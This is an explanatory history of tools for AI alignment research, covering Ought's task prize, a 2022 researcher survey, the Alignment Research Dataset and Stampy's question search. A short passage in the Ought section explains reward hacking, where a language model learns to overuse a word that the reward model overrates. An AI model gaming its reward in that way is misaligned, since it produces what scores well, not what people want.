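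MIT CSAIL's *Conceptual Multiverse Demo* applies branching to an AI system's reasoning. The system works through a series of questions, each with several possible answers, and different answers lead to different final outputs. Its branches differ because of answers that the user can read and disagree with, whereas two branches in Loom may differ only because of random sampling. This makes the demo closer to the visible steps that Ought wanted.

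## Spring 2022: researchers are asked what help they need

Janus built Loom to solve a problem in their own work, and Ought turned to literature search after asking the people who signed up for Elicit, probably few of whom were alignment researchers. In spring 2022 two groups asked alignment researchers directly what help they needed. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme that mostly helps junior researchers enter the field, surveyed alignment researchers about how they worked and which tools they wanted. Ought offered money for exact descriptions of tasks worth automating.

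### Tools to have ready before the next model

The AI Safety Camp team planned a suite of tools based on language models. It compared the project to Elicit, but wanted to tailor its tools to alignment and involve the researcher more closely in each step. One tool might condense existing research into summaries or expand a rough outline into a draft for the Alignment Forum. Another might suggest counterexamples, counterarguments or new directions to someone brainstorming. The team was optimistic partly because of its members' own experience of writing and brainstorming with language models.

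The team thought a much stronger future model would matter more than GPT-3. It called this model GPT-(N−1), apparently meaning the last generation before a model that transforms the world. The team wanted to get very good alignment research out of GPT-(N−1) as soon as it appeared, and hoped that for the first six months people would use the tools disproportionately for alignment. That required having the interfaces, the supply of data and the engineers in place beforehand. Building early would also teach the team what researchers found useful. The data came from the collection of alignment writing that the team assembled that spring.

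This plan assumes that work done for one model carries over to the next. Interfaces and collected texts probably do, but prompts are less durable, since InstructGPT had just made many of the tricks for steering the original GPT-3 unnecessary.

A commenter on the survey's announcement, who seems to have written the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research in the field, wondered how well a model fine-tuned on the newsletter would summarize new posts. The commenter guessed that it would do badly, but would have welcomed the time saved if it did well. Someone replied that the prompt for a base model could be labeled as a newsletter summary that readers had rated highly, in the hope that the model would then write a better one. This could easily fail, because a model might instead learn that highly rated summaries are longer.

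### How 22 researchers spent their time

The survey opened on 22 March 2022 and drew 22 responses. Respondents could skip any question, so some questions had fewer answers. About half of the respondents published mainly on the Alignment Forum. The team published the results in December.

Respondents spent most of their time reading, writing, brainstorming and discussing ideas with colleagues. The mix depended on the kind of research. People who worked on concepts and theory read posts and papers, took notes, connected ideas and tried to work out which questions to ask. People who wrote software, including those who studied the inner workings of neural networks, spent by far the most time coding and debugging. One of them put the share at 70 to 75%.

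Other answers varied just as widely. One respondent spent 60% of their time thinking alone, and another spent 45% writing and editing blog posts, often working out the ideas as they wrote. A third spent about 20% staring into space and letting ideas come up, and said they were not conscious of most of what was happening. The tools of 2022 probably could not have taken over any of that.

The time respondents spent on an activity was a poor guide to how much they valued it. One who ran experiments spent 50% of their time programming, 20% reading and 15% developing ideas, but thought developing ideas probably had the highest impact. Another spent less than 2% of their time discussing ideas but called it the most valuable thing they did, and would have done more of it if they had known enough people in the field.

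When the team asked where insights came from, respondents most often mentioned conversation, ahead of reading, writing and solitary thought. They explained ideas to other researchers or to non-experts, and the insight often came later, while they digested what they had heard. Several also valued criticism of their drafts. The team concluded that tools should make it easier for researchers to talk to each other, or offer them an AI system to talk to.

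### What held them back

Many complaints were about reading. Respondents had too many papers and posts to get through, struggled to find the relevant ones, and thought the share worth reading was falling. Some also had trouble finding out who was working on what, or suspected that someone had already had their idea under another name. Semantic search might help with the last problem.

Writing was slow, especially for anyone trying to explain a difficult idea accessibly. People who ran experiments lost time to bugs and to the delay between thinking of an experiment and running it. A theorist struggled to turn an intuition into a suitable mathematical model and then prove something about it.

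The remaining problems look harder for software to fix. One respondent's biggest difficulty was not knowing whether an idea was good or worth sharing. Another could not think of experiments that would advance theory rather than only look like progress. A third had so many notes that they could not find the relevant ones when a problem came up. A search program could not have found all of them, because the respondent kept some only on paper for security.

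Google Docs was the most popular place for notes and drafts, with 11 mentions, followed by pen and paper with six and the note-taking program Roam with five. Any new tool therefore had to fit in with several other programs. One Roam user already had trouble exporting notes to other formats.

### An imitation colleague was the favourite

The team described several possible tools and asked whether each would make the respondent more productive. Many respondents strongly agreed that they would benefit from AI versions of their favourite alignment researchers that could comment on their writing. This fits with how much they valued conversation. For someone without contacts in the field, such a tool might have been the only source of feedback. One respondent would have preferred a single critic that combined all these researchers.

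Summaries of alignment research also appealed to people with too much to read. Respondents were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum where GPT would write posts and comments and people would vote on which to transfer to the real forum. One respondent thought it would be entertaining but possibly distracting.

Respondents also had ideas of their own:

- A better search engine and recommendations for alignment research.
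- A chatbot attached to each paper that answers questions about it.
- An editor that rewrites a passage in the middle of a draft, taking account of the text on both sides.
- A mathematical assistant that turns intuitions into formulas, suggests conjectures and tries to prove them.
- A program for splitting a question into smaller ones, with suggestions from a language model.

The last of these is close to what Ought was building. The respondent wanted to arrange on the screen possible answers and ways of splitting a question. Above all, they wanted the program to connect to automated theorem proving.

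The team also interviewed a few people, who asked that a tool cite the relevant papers whenever it answered a question or made a claim. GPT-3 on its own did not reliably do this. Interviewees also wanted to know which parts of a new paper they had not already read elsewhere, and wanted comments attached to particular passages, as in Google Docs. One idea was to record a conversation and turn it into a blog post.

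Some respondents worried that if the writing tools worked, they could lead to more half-digested posts and bury good ideas from newcomers. Respondents already had more to read than they could manage, so a tool that saved each writer a few hours might take up more of readers' time than it saved. One commenter questioned the focus on literature altogether, thinking that progress might depend less on digesting large bodies of research than on understanding strange, half-formed ideas from a few people.

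### What the survey can support

The survey is good evidence that some alignment researchers wanted help with reading, writing and feedback. Ought had found similar demand among the people who signed up for Elicit. But both groups chose to answer questions from people building AI tools, and researchers who saw no use for such tools had less reason to reply.

The sample was also too small for precise figures. If 11 of 22 people chosen at random from a large field liked a tool, the share of the whole field that likes it could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. These 22 were not chosen at random, so the true uncertainty is larger.

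The team told respondents to assume that each tool worked, even if that seemed unrealistic with GPT-3. This was sensible for a team planning for later models, but it means the answers measure how much people would like a good imitation of an expert. A bad imitation might be worse than none, since a beginner could abandon a promising idea because of a fluent but mistaken objection. One respondent doubted that the most valuable tools would become useful in time to matter.

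To save time, a member of the team used GPT-3 to pick out the key points from the open-ended answers. Models of the time often invented facts even when they were supposed to use only the supplied text, and the team did not say how closely it checked GPT-3's lists against the answers. The quotations the team published are therefore more reliable evidence than the lists of themes, and the order of those lists deserves little weight.

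The team noted that the survey described researchers' current habits, which were probably far from ideal. People may also fail to ask for a tool they have never seen. The team expected to learn more once researchers could try prototypes, but in December it still described this as future work. It intended to keep most of the tools private so that people making AI more capable could not use them.

### If a third of the work stays hard

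Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, posted in late April 2022, offered $200 to $2,000 for each research task accepted into a planned dataset. Ought hoped to make progress on a disagreement about how much AI could help with alignment before it became powerful enough to transform the world. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano expected it to help a great deal, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, thought any system able to do such research would already be dangerous.

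Ought wrote that everyone would probably agree that a language model can help someone write a paper slightly faster, but asked whether such help adds up. If 70% of alignment research is easy enough to automate and 30% is too hard for AI to help with, the 30% still limits progress.

Consider a project that takes 100 days, of which 70 are easy work and 30 are hard. If a tool makes the easy work twice as fast, the project takes 35 + 30 = 65 days, and the overall pace rises by a factor of 100/65, or about 1.5. This is the general form of Amdahl's law, which came up as an objection to cyborgism: if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For p = 0.7 this gives:

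| Speed of the easy 70% | Days for the whole project | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times as fast | 65 | 1.5 times as fast |
| 5 times as fast | 44 | 2.3 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 37 | 2.7 times as fast |
| Instantaneous | 30 | 3.3 times as fast |

A tool that speeds up only the easy part can make the project at most 3.3 times as fast. Further speedups also save less time. Doubling the speed of the easy work saves 35 days, while going from ten times as fast to instantaneous saves only seven.

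Checking the tool's output reduces the gain. If the tool halves the easy work but the researcher spends ten days looking for its mistakes, the project takes 75 days, which is only 1.3 times as fast. If checking takes 35 days, the tool saves no time.

The survey answers give an idea of what p might be for one tool. The respondent who spent half their time programming would work 1.33 times as fast with a tool that doubled their programming speed. A tool that doubled their speed at reading papers, which took a fifth of their time, would make them only 1.11 times as fast.

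Whether a 3.3-fold speedup is enough depends on how long solving alignment would take without it and how soon dangerous AI arrives. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away. If solving alignment would take 20 years at the present pace, automating the easy 70% of the work would cut that to six, which is soon enough. If it would take 50 years, the same automation would cut that to 15, which is too late.

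The calculation also treats the hard part as fixed. Better feedback might help a researcher drop a bad idea in a week instead of a year, even though discussing ideas takes very little of their time. Ought therefore preferred tasks that would help with the hardest parts of alignment, such as generating good new ideas for an open problem, over summarizing existing papers.

### What counted as a task

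Ought suspected that people who disagreed about automating "alignment research" might have different activities in mind. Concrete tasks would show whether the disagreement was real. Ought could also use them to test whether the language models of the time could already help, and to guide its plans for Elicit.

Each task description covered the researcher's situation, the kind of input the software would receive and the kind of output it should return. It could also limit the information available to the software. Each task needed 2 to 20 examples, each pairing an input with an ideal output. The task had to be one where software would substantially help the researcher if its outputs were roughly as good as those in the examples.

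Limits on what information the software can use matter when the answers are already public. One of Ought's own examples is a request for new ideas on how to get a model to report information it has about events that people cannot observe. Proposals for this problem had recently won a contest, so Ought excluded the contest's results to keep the software from scoring well by repeating a winning entry.

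Another of Ought's examples was about answering questions on a research paper. The paper describes how OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries that people like, by much the same method as it later used for InstructGPT. The second model, which predicts people's preferences, is called the reward model. A "KL penalty" subtracts from its score when the language model's probabilities move far from those it had before this stage of training. The whole task reads as follows, with Ought's answers shortened:

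| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | An alignment researcher is trying to understand a paper. The system is useful if it conveys the key ideas faster or more reliably than reading the paper would. |
| Type of input | A paper and the conversation so far between the researcher and an assistant |
| Type of output | The assistant's answer to the researcher's question |
| Information limits | Web data up to 27 April 2022 |
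| Instance 1, input | The paper on summaries, with the question of why it uses a KL penalty |
| Instance 1, ideal output | The penalty keeps the model's summaries similar to those the reward model saw in its own training. |
| Instance 2, input | The same material and the first answer, with the question of why the summaries need to stay similar |
| Instance 2, ideal output | The reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar summaries and will overrate some of them. Without the penalty, the language model learns to produce the ones it overrates. |

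To illustrate the second answer, Ought described a reward model whose training data includes only a few summaries containing a certain word, all of which people rated highly. The reward model may then give a high score to any summary with that word, and the language model will learn to use the word everywhere, whether or not it makes sense.

Matching Ought's answers is a demanding standard for a research assistant. The first answer largely restates a passage in the paper, but the second combines the paper's results with general knowledge about training and adds its own example. There is also no automatic way to score the software's answer, so a person who understands the subject has to judge whether it is as good as Ought's.

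A few instances can specify a task, but they cannot measure performance well. With only two instances, a model that succeeds 80% of the time would get a perfect score in 64% of tests. Ought said it wanted many different tasks more than many instances of each, and planned to collect more data later for the best tasks.

Ought also warned that a language model's failure at a task as written was only slight evidence against using AI for alignment research. It thought a model would more likely do some steps of a longer program, like the ones Ought was building, than complete a whole task by itself.

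Ought set the size of each prize by considering the number of instances and other qualities, including how different the task was from the others and how easily someone could generate more examples. It favoured tasks that would help alignment research more than other AI research. For instance, turning a rough proposal into code for an experiment would help both equally, while checking philosophical arguments about human values might mainly help alignment. Anyone who built on somebody else's task would share the prize with them.

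### What people sent in

Readers posted more than twenty tasks in the comments before the deadline of 31 May. Several match wishes from the survey and interviews. One task was to compare a new paper with a researcher's notes and list only the ideas new to the researcher. Another was to listen to a researcher talk through an idea and draft a post, and a third was to reply to an alignment proposal with its common criticisms. Ought had invited the camp's survey respondents to turn their answers into tasks, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

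A few submissions were specific to alignment. In one, the researcher describes a goal for an AI system and the software works out what would achieve it most fully. If the goal is to maximize smiles, the answer might be to fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces. Another task was to predict why Yudkowsky would consider an approach doomed. Someone replied asking for limits on the software's information, so that it would have to work out his objection instead of looking up what he had already written.

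The most ambitious proposal was to have software search past writing on alignment for hidden errors and implications. Its author thought that the models of the time would be poor at this, but that one real discovery could justify reading thousands of false alarms. If one alarm in a thousand is real and each takes five minutes to judge, an expert would spend about 83 hours per discovery, which is worthwhile if it overturns a mistaken assumption behind years of work. This estimate depends on the expert recognizing the real discovery, and subtle errors probably take much longer than five minutes to judge.

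Writing good instances was harder than describing a task. One participant wanted software to list the background knowledge needed to understand a concept, and tried to write the ideal outputs by hand. The list for "Bayesian network", a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, began with probability and graph theory and soon reached basic terms such as "edge". The participant gave up on "computability" after a few entries. They could not decide which prerequisites mattered most or how narrowly to define them, and found that the answer depended on the paper where the concept appeared.

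Ought had met a similar difficulty when it asked people to split up questions. The failed attempt was still informative, because if an expert cannot write down the ideal output, nobody can easily tell whether software has produced it.

Other submissions had little to do with alignment. One showed how to divide a hen welfare project among a legislative assistant, a historian and a vet, and another ranked possible causes of obesity. Ought found both tasks potentially interesting but asked for examples about AI alignment. Several proposals included no finished examples.

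After the deadline, Ought thanked the participants and said two people would review the submissions over the following week. It promised to message the winners and publish a summary. It had earlier said it would release the tasks in a standard format under an open-source licence. It is unclear how many tasks won prizes, how much Ought paid or whether it ever released the dataset. LessWrong's *bounties active* list still included the competition in 2025, almost three years after submissions closed.

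## June 2022: a machine-readable collection of alignment writing

In June 2022 Kirchner and colleagues, the AI Safety Camp team that had surveyed researchers, released a large collection of alignment writing in machine-readable form, along with a paper analysing it. The collection extended lists that other people had been compiling by hand. Ought, by contrast, may never have released its dataset of research tasks.

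### The lists that came before

The most systematic of these was Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. It was meant to help donors judge organisations and to serve as a base for later projects. For 2016 to 2020, it aimed to list every paper, book and report by safety-focused organisations, which came to about 360 items. It also had about 570 other items, including blog posts and older work, but its coverage of these was patchy.

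Riedel and Deibel had used other people's lists, which they found were rarely updated and hard to process with software. They asked organisations to publish machine-readable bibliographies.

They counted a paper as safety research only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, and excluded papers that someone would probably have written anyway. They admitted that this was subjective. A researcher objected in the comments that the database favoured well-known organisations. It listed AugMix, a paper with co-authors at DeepMind, but not another paper from the same year with the same first author and four times as many citations. One of the compilers, for whom the database was a side project, replied that they had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers and that neither of them had the technical expertise to judge which papers were notable.

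The Alignment Newsletter kept a spreadsheet of its summaries, and a separate website let people search Riedel and Deibel's database with those summaries attached. One visitor found that a well-known OpenAI blog post about computing power was missing.

Kirchner and colleagues complained that earlier lists left out relevant sources, fell out of date and did not give programs easy access to the data. The last complaint is a little unfair to Riedel and Deibel, whose database anyone could download as a spreadsheet, though it contained references and fine-tuning a language model requires the texts themselves.

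### What went into the collection

Kirchner and colleagues counted the following texts as alignment writing:

| Source | Texts |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Posts from blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Papers on arXiv, a preprint server | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Other reports and articles | 372 |
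| Books | 23 |
| Total | 6,062 |

They also gathered texts for comparison, including 28,252 LessWrong posts, 1,679 papers that the alignment papers cited, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics. They put the whole dataset at about 89 million tokens, or 54 million words. Reading it all at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take almost 15 months. The dataset was about 0.03% of the size of the text used to train GPT-3, which was enough to fine-tune an existing model but far too little to train a comparable one from scratch.

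The team copied forum posts from GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, and left out meetup announcements. It extracted the text of papers from their source files or from PDFs, and transcribed recordings with speech-to-text software. Contractors then corrected the transcripts, but the project page for version 1.0, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, still included a request for volunteers to help clean them.

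The dataset stores each text as one record with named fields. A paper's record includes its title, authors, date, abstract, full text and bibliography. It also has a "citation level", which is 0 for a paper the team chose as alignment research, 1 for a paper cited by one of those, and so on. A program can therefore select, for example, all level-0 papers from 2021.

The team decided which blogs were relevant, and it sometimes judged relevance loosely. Qualia Computing, a blog about consciousness, supplied 278 texts, about a fifth of all the blog posts. The collection could not include private messages or unpublished notes, and Riedel and Deibel had noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute no longer published its research by default.

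### Sorting the field into five groups

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to see whether they could identify the field's subfields from the texts themselves. They used only Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers and computed an embedding for each with the SPECTER model. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

They then sorted the embeddings into groups with a method called k-means. The user first chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The team chose five groups and named them after looking at their most prolific authors and most common words:

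| Group | Articles | Subject | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | AI systems that act in an environment | S. Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory | S. Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | J. Steinhardt (20) |
| AI governance | 383 | How society can manage the arrival of advanced AI | D. Kokotajlo (21) |
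| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people want and acting on it | S. Armstrong (54) |

The sizes are best taken as approximate, since they total 3,201, while the paper's counts of forum posts and preprints total 2,845.

A few people wrote much of the work on foundations. The five most prolific authors account for up to 45% of the articles in that group, compared with up to 13% in tool alignment. The true shares are lower if some of them wrote articles together. The team measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has published the same number of articles and approaches 1 when one person has published nearly all of them. For example, it is 0.5 if three researchers have one article each and a fourth has nine.

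The team mapped the field with a program called UMAP, which reduced the 768 numbers in each embedding to two. UMAP finds each article's nearest neighbours, 250 in this case, and keeps them close together where possible. Some distortion is inevitable. For example, four points can all be the same distance from one another in three dimensions but not on a flat page. The team therefore formed the groups from the full embeddings and used the map only to display them.

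### Why five?

K-means finds as many groups as the user requests, so it cannot determine how many subfields exist. Adding groups always allows a closer fit, and with one group per article the fit is perfect. A common way to choose the number of groups, k, is to plot the remaining error for each k and look for an "elbow", the point after which more groups reduce the error much less.

Suppose six articles lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 5, 6, 20 and 21. The error is the sum of the squared distances from each article to the centre of its group:

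| Number of groups | Best grouping | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six together | 434.8 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 5, 6 and 20, 21 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 0, 1 and 5, 6 and 20, 21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | As above, with one pair split | 1.0 |
| 6 | Each article alone | 0 |

Going from one group to two removes almost all of the error, so the size of the drop favors two groups. But going from two to three removes 94% of the remaining error, which is a good reason to choose three. Both choices describe the data accurately, at different levels of detail.

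Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of five groups was partly subjective. They also warned that articles in the same group may use different methods or belong to different research programmes. The group names are also a matter of interpretation. In the paper's appendix, they call the agent alignment group "reinforcement learning", which is a training method, and the tool alignment group "language modeling".

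Differences in style may also have affected the grouping. SPECTER may place an abstract and the opening of a forum post apart even when they are about the same idea, because they are written differently. The agent alignment and tool alignment groups are mostly preprints, while the other three are mostly forum posts, so some of the separation could reflect where people published.

Even so, the groups are recognizable. Different authors dominate most of them, although the input did not include authors' names. The grouping is therefore a reasonable first guide for a newcomer, but weak evidence that the field has exactly these five parts.

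### A filter for finding new papers

When Kirchner and colleagues counted articles by year, they found that preprints fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. Riedel and Deibel had found a similar drop, from 73 technical papers by safety organisations in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and could not fully explain it. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the drop in their data came from missing papers. They had started from Riedel and Deibel's list and added to it by hand, so newer papers were less likely to be included.

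The team trained a classifier to look for the missing papers. Its positive examples were the 707 alignment papers, and its negative examples were the 1,679 other papers that those papers cited. The team used 80% of the papers for training and kept the rest for testing.

The classifier used logistic regression. It multiplied each number in a paper's embedding by a learned weight, added the products and a constant, and converted the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, 4 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of −0.4. Then z = 2 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 1, and the score is about 0.73.

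On the test papers, the classifier had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen alignment paper had a 75% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen paper from the rest. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would have an AUC of 1.

This means that the classifier ranked one pair in four in the wrong order, though the paper calls it good performance. The test was hard, since papers cited by alignment researchers are often on closely related subjects. The classifier also reliably rejected the quantum physics papers and accepted Alignment Forum posts, but rejecting quantum physics is much easier and doesn't show much about how well the classifier can tell alignment from the rest of AI.

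The team then scored every paper in arXiv's AI section and accepted those that scored above 75%. It chose this cut-off after looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and at some individual papers. The cut-off is unrelated to the AUC, which happens to be the same number. The filter added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as the team had chosen by hand.

### How many of the 4,621 were about alignment?

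Nobody seems to have checked most of the added papers. Daniel O'Connell later wrote code for loading a copy of the dataset. According to the description published with it, the maintainers could not be certain that these papers were about alignment. They marked papers confirmed by hand as "pos" and the rest as "unlabeled", and included the full text only of confirmed papers. O'Connell's code skips entries without text, so its users would not have received the unconfirmed papers.

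This caution was sensible, because a filter that rejects nearly all irrelevant papers can still produce a list made up mostly of irrelevant papers. Suppose an AI section has 50,000 papers, of which 2% are about alignment, and the filter accepts 60% of those and 5% of the rest:

| | Papers | Accepted by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| About alignment | 1,000 | 600 |
| About something else | 49,000 | 2,450 |
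| Total | 50,000 | 3,050 |

About one in five accepted papers (600 of 3,050) is about alignment. If 20% of the section were about alignment, the same filter would accept 6,000 relevant papers and 2,000 others, so three in four accepted papers would be relevant. That fraction depends heavily on the base rate, the share of relevant papers before filtering.

For the same reason, a score of 75% does not mean that a paper has a 75% chance of being relevant. The classifier's training data had 707 alignment papers and 1,679 others, a ratio of about 1 to 2.4. In the invented AI section the ratio is 1 to 49, about 21 times lower. A score of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Dividing those odds by 21 gives about 1 to 7, or a 13% chance, assuming the scores were accurate for the training mix and the other papers resemble the ones in training.

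The filter could still save a researcher a lot of work. In the invented case, someone browsing the section would look at 50 papers to find one about alignment, but only about five on the filtered list. The filtered list would leave out 400 relevant papers, which may be acceptable for keeping up with a field but not for a systematic review.

The unchecked papers are a bigger problem for the paper's claim about growth. After adding them, Kirchner and colleagues found that alignment preprints had increased as rapidly as Alignment Forum posts. But if a filter lets through a fixed share of irrelevant papers, it will accept more papers whenever AI research expands, even if the amount of alignment research stays the same. So the added papers alone cannot show how fast alignment research was growing.

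The team also redrew its map with the added papers and found the five groups still in distinct regions. But the team did not rerun k-means on the larger set, so this shows only that the original groups stayed together on the new map.

### Three prototypes

Kirchner and colleagues built three early tools on the collection. The first was an interactive version of the map that displayed an article's title when a user selected its point. A newcomer who knew one article could use the map to see which other articles were near it.

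The second tool wrote short summaries of alignment articles. The team fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters, on the collection and prompted it for summaries. GPT-J had about 3% as many parameters as GPT-3, but the team could train and run it without OpenAI's permission.

The third was a search engine that took an article instead of a question. The user entered the address of an Alignment Forum post, and the program extracted the text, computed its SPECTER embedding and listed the articles with the most similar embeddings. Each result had an "Explain" button that sent the abstracts of both articles to an OpenAI model, which wrote an analysis of their similarities and differences.

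This tool suited the survey respondents who suspected that someone had already had their idea under another name. The explanation could help them decide whether to open an article the search found.

The paper shows what the prototypes looked like but does not measure how well they worked. The team could have tested the summaries using the collection, in which it had matched each of the 420 newsletter summaries with the original article. It could have kept 50 of these pairs out of the fine-tuning, had GPT-J summarize the 50 articles, and asked researchers to compare the results with the newsletter's summaries without knowing which was which.

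### Training on posts and their scores

The team also planned to fine-tune models on forum posts labelled with the author's username and the post's karma, a score based on readers' votes. The models would learn how posts differ by author and score, so a user who wanted a better draft could start the prompt with a high score or the name of someone known to be good at the task. The team considered adding similar labels to papers by people who did not post on the forum.

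This plan's main weakness is that karma depends on more than quality. Suppose news about AI companies typically gets 200 points and careful technical posts get 40, because more people read the news. A model asked for a post with 200 points may then write about companies when the user wanted a better technical argument. Using an author's name has a similar problem, since a model can copy the author's favourite phrases and topics without reasoning as well.

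The choice of texts also influences what a model writes. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the dataset's page on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and data), warns that LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk, and advises caution when training text-generating models on them.

More basically, finished articles leave out most of the work that led to them. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that a dataset of alignment documents already exists but argues that such documents give little insight into the step-by-step process of research. A paper usually presents the experiment that worked and omits the ideas its authors dropped beforehand. The post suggests that comments could help teach a model to judge and improve its own ideas. Comments do show people finding mistakes and changing their minds,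 but O'Connell's code ignored them because nested replies did not fit the site's format.

In spring 2022 a member said the team was fine-tuning models on the collection and trying to get them to do useful tasks. The only result in the June paper is the GPT-J summarizer. It is unclear whether labelling posts with karma ever produced better drafts.

### Volunteers take over

Readers welcomed the dataset and asked for more sources. The team soon extended its code to collect posts from the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader offered to pay for a version people could keep on their phones, so that the field's writing would survive a global catastrophe.

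By September 2022, volunteers from Stampy, a project that answers the public's questions about AI safety, were working with the dataset. One of them wrote in *AI Alignment Literature* (2022) that several of Stampy's software engineers had decided to work on AI safety full-time and formed a group called Alignment Ecosystem Development. The group's new project was to make the dataset searchable for alignment researchers, and the volunteer had already put a few prototypes online. Stampy's volunteers later maintained the dataset and built a question-answering service on it.

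They also changed its contents to favor quality over quantity. According to StampyAI's page, the dataset now takes only selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It also includes course readings, videos and more blogs, but no longer includes Qualia Computing. The page describes the dataset as a work in progress.

Updates to the public copy became rare. In August 2024, the file listing for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* showed 302 recorded changes, but the latest data upload was nine months old.

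In 2026 someone new to the field built another database because they could not find a good way to search for relevant papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes how they first had Claude, Anthropic's language model, find about 350 safety papers. They then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and had Claude read and summarize the roughly 3,000 it confidently classified as AI safety. Later additions brought the database to almost 4,000 papers.

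Starting from citations makes filtering easier because a larger share of the collected papers is relevant. If Claude was right about the 3,000, that share was three in eight. The hypothetical filter from the earlier example, which accepts 60% of relevant papers and 5% of others, would then produce a list in which 88% of papers were relevant. But this method favours work connected to the starting papers and misses most blog posts. The new database had nothing from the online journal Distill, for example, while the 2022 collection had 49 of its articles.

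Its author also thought that many, probably most, of the papers were not substantive. Filtering for relevance does not solve that problem, so a researcher with 4,000 relevant papers still has to work out which to read.

Commenters asked whether Claude's search had found the Alignment Research Dataset. Someone who works on the dataset replied that the copy on Hugging Face was out of date and that they themselves were the main obstacle to updating it. They recommended using the dataset's code instead, although it needed work and did not collect comments. The new database's author has since started using that code to add posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs.

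## 2020 to 2022: search and question answering about alignment

The volunteers who took over the collection of alignment writing came from Stampy, a project that mainly served people new to the subject. It began in about 2020 in the community around Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Volunteers gathered questions from the comments on his videos and from his Discord server, where a bot also called Stampy helped collect them. They picked the most interesting questions, wrote answers on a wiki and reviewed one another's work.

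Non-experts could write the answers. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment* describes four students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, all very new to AI, who worked on answers for three hours a week over six weeks. They reported that this was a more engaging way to learn about alignment. But beginners easily miss mistakes in their own explanations, so the quality of the answers depended on reviewers.

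### Matching a question to an answer

By 2022 the wiki had several hundred questions, too many for a visitor to read through. Stampy's developers first planned to search them with GPT-3's embeddings. Each search would have cost money, so the site would have had to wait until a visitor finished typing before searching.

One volunteer instead used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a much smaller model that could run in the visitor's browser. It represented each question with 512 numbers, while the largest GPT-3 model used 12,288. The file of stored embeddings shrank from more than 150 megabytes to about 1.5. The volunteer accepted some loss of accuracy because the site could now update its suggestions after every letter a visitor typed.

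The developers computed the embeddings of the stored questions in advance, so the browser only had to embed the visitor's question and compare the result with them. Every embedding had a length of 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings was the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For example, the similarity of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The site listed the five stored questions with the highest scores, and the visitor could open any of them to read the answer.

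The site compared questions with other questions. SBERT's *Semantic Search*, a guide to a widely used embedding library, calls this symmetric search because the two texts have about the same length and content. Its example is "How to learn Python online?" and "How to learn Python on the web?" The volunteer also tried embedding Stampy's answers but saw no marked improvement.

Embeddings also helped clean up the wiki, which had many duplicate questions because they came from several places. 10,000 questions form about 50 million pairs. Finding the closest pairs takes roughly 65 hours with a model that reads both questions of every pair together, but about five seconds with one that embeds each question once and then compares the embeddings. Volunteers chose an embedding model by having experts judge the pairs that several models proposed. They then reviewed the closest pairs and decided which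 version to keep.

### When the nearest question is the wrong one

Invented scores show how the search could succeed or fail. Suppose the wiki has an answer to "Why can't we turn an AI off if it becomes dangerous?", and this is the nearest stored question for two visitors:

| Visitor's question | Similarity | Does the stored answer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't somebody just pull the plug? | 0.74 | Yes |
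| Why can't an AI turn itself off if it becomes dangerous? | 0.91 | No |

The first visitor's question means nearly the same as the stored one but shares hardly any words with it, so a keyword search would probably have missed the match. The second visitor used almost the same words to ask a different question, why the AI would not shut itself down. A rule that hid all matches scoring below 0.8 would reject the good match and keep the bad one.

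Stampy's search always returned the nearest stored question, even if the wiki had nothing on the subject. The site showed visitors the stored questions before the answers, so they could see when the top result was about something else. Visitors who found nothing suitable could ask the editors for a new answer.

Some visitors don't yet know what they want to ask. In a question thread that Stampy's volunteers ran, someone asked why an AI that only answers questions would not be safe. After reading the replies, they decided they should have asked why it would be a catastrophic risk to mankind, since people could obviously use such a system in dangerous ways. A search program would have matched only the first version of the question.

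### Quoting a passage or writing a new answer

Returning a stored answer only works if somebody has written one. *Stampy NLP*, the documentation for the language software of the site later named AISafety.info, describes another approach called Extract QA. The program finds the ten passages closest to the question. A second model then marks where an answer starts and ends in each passage, and the program ranks the ten extracts by the model's confidence.

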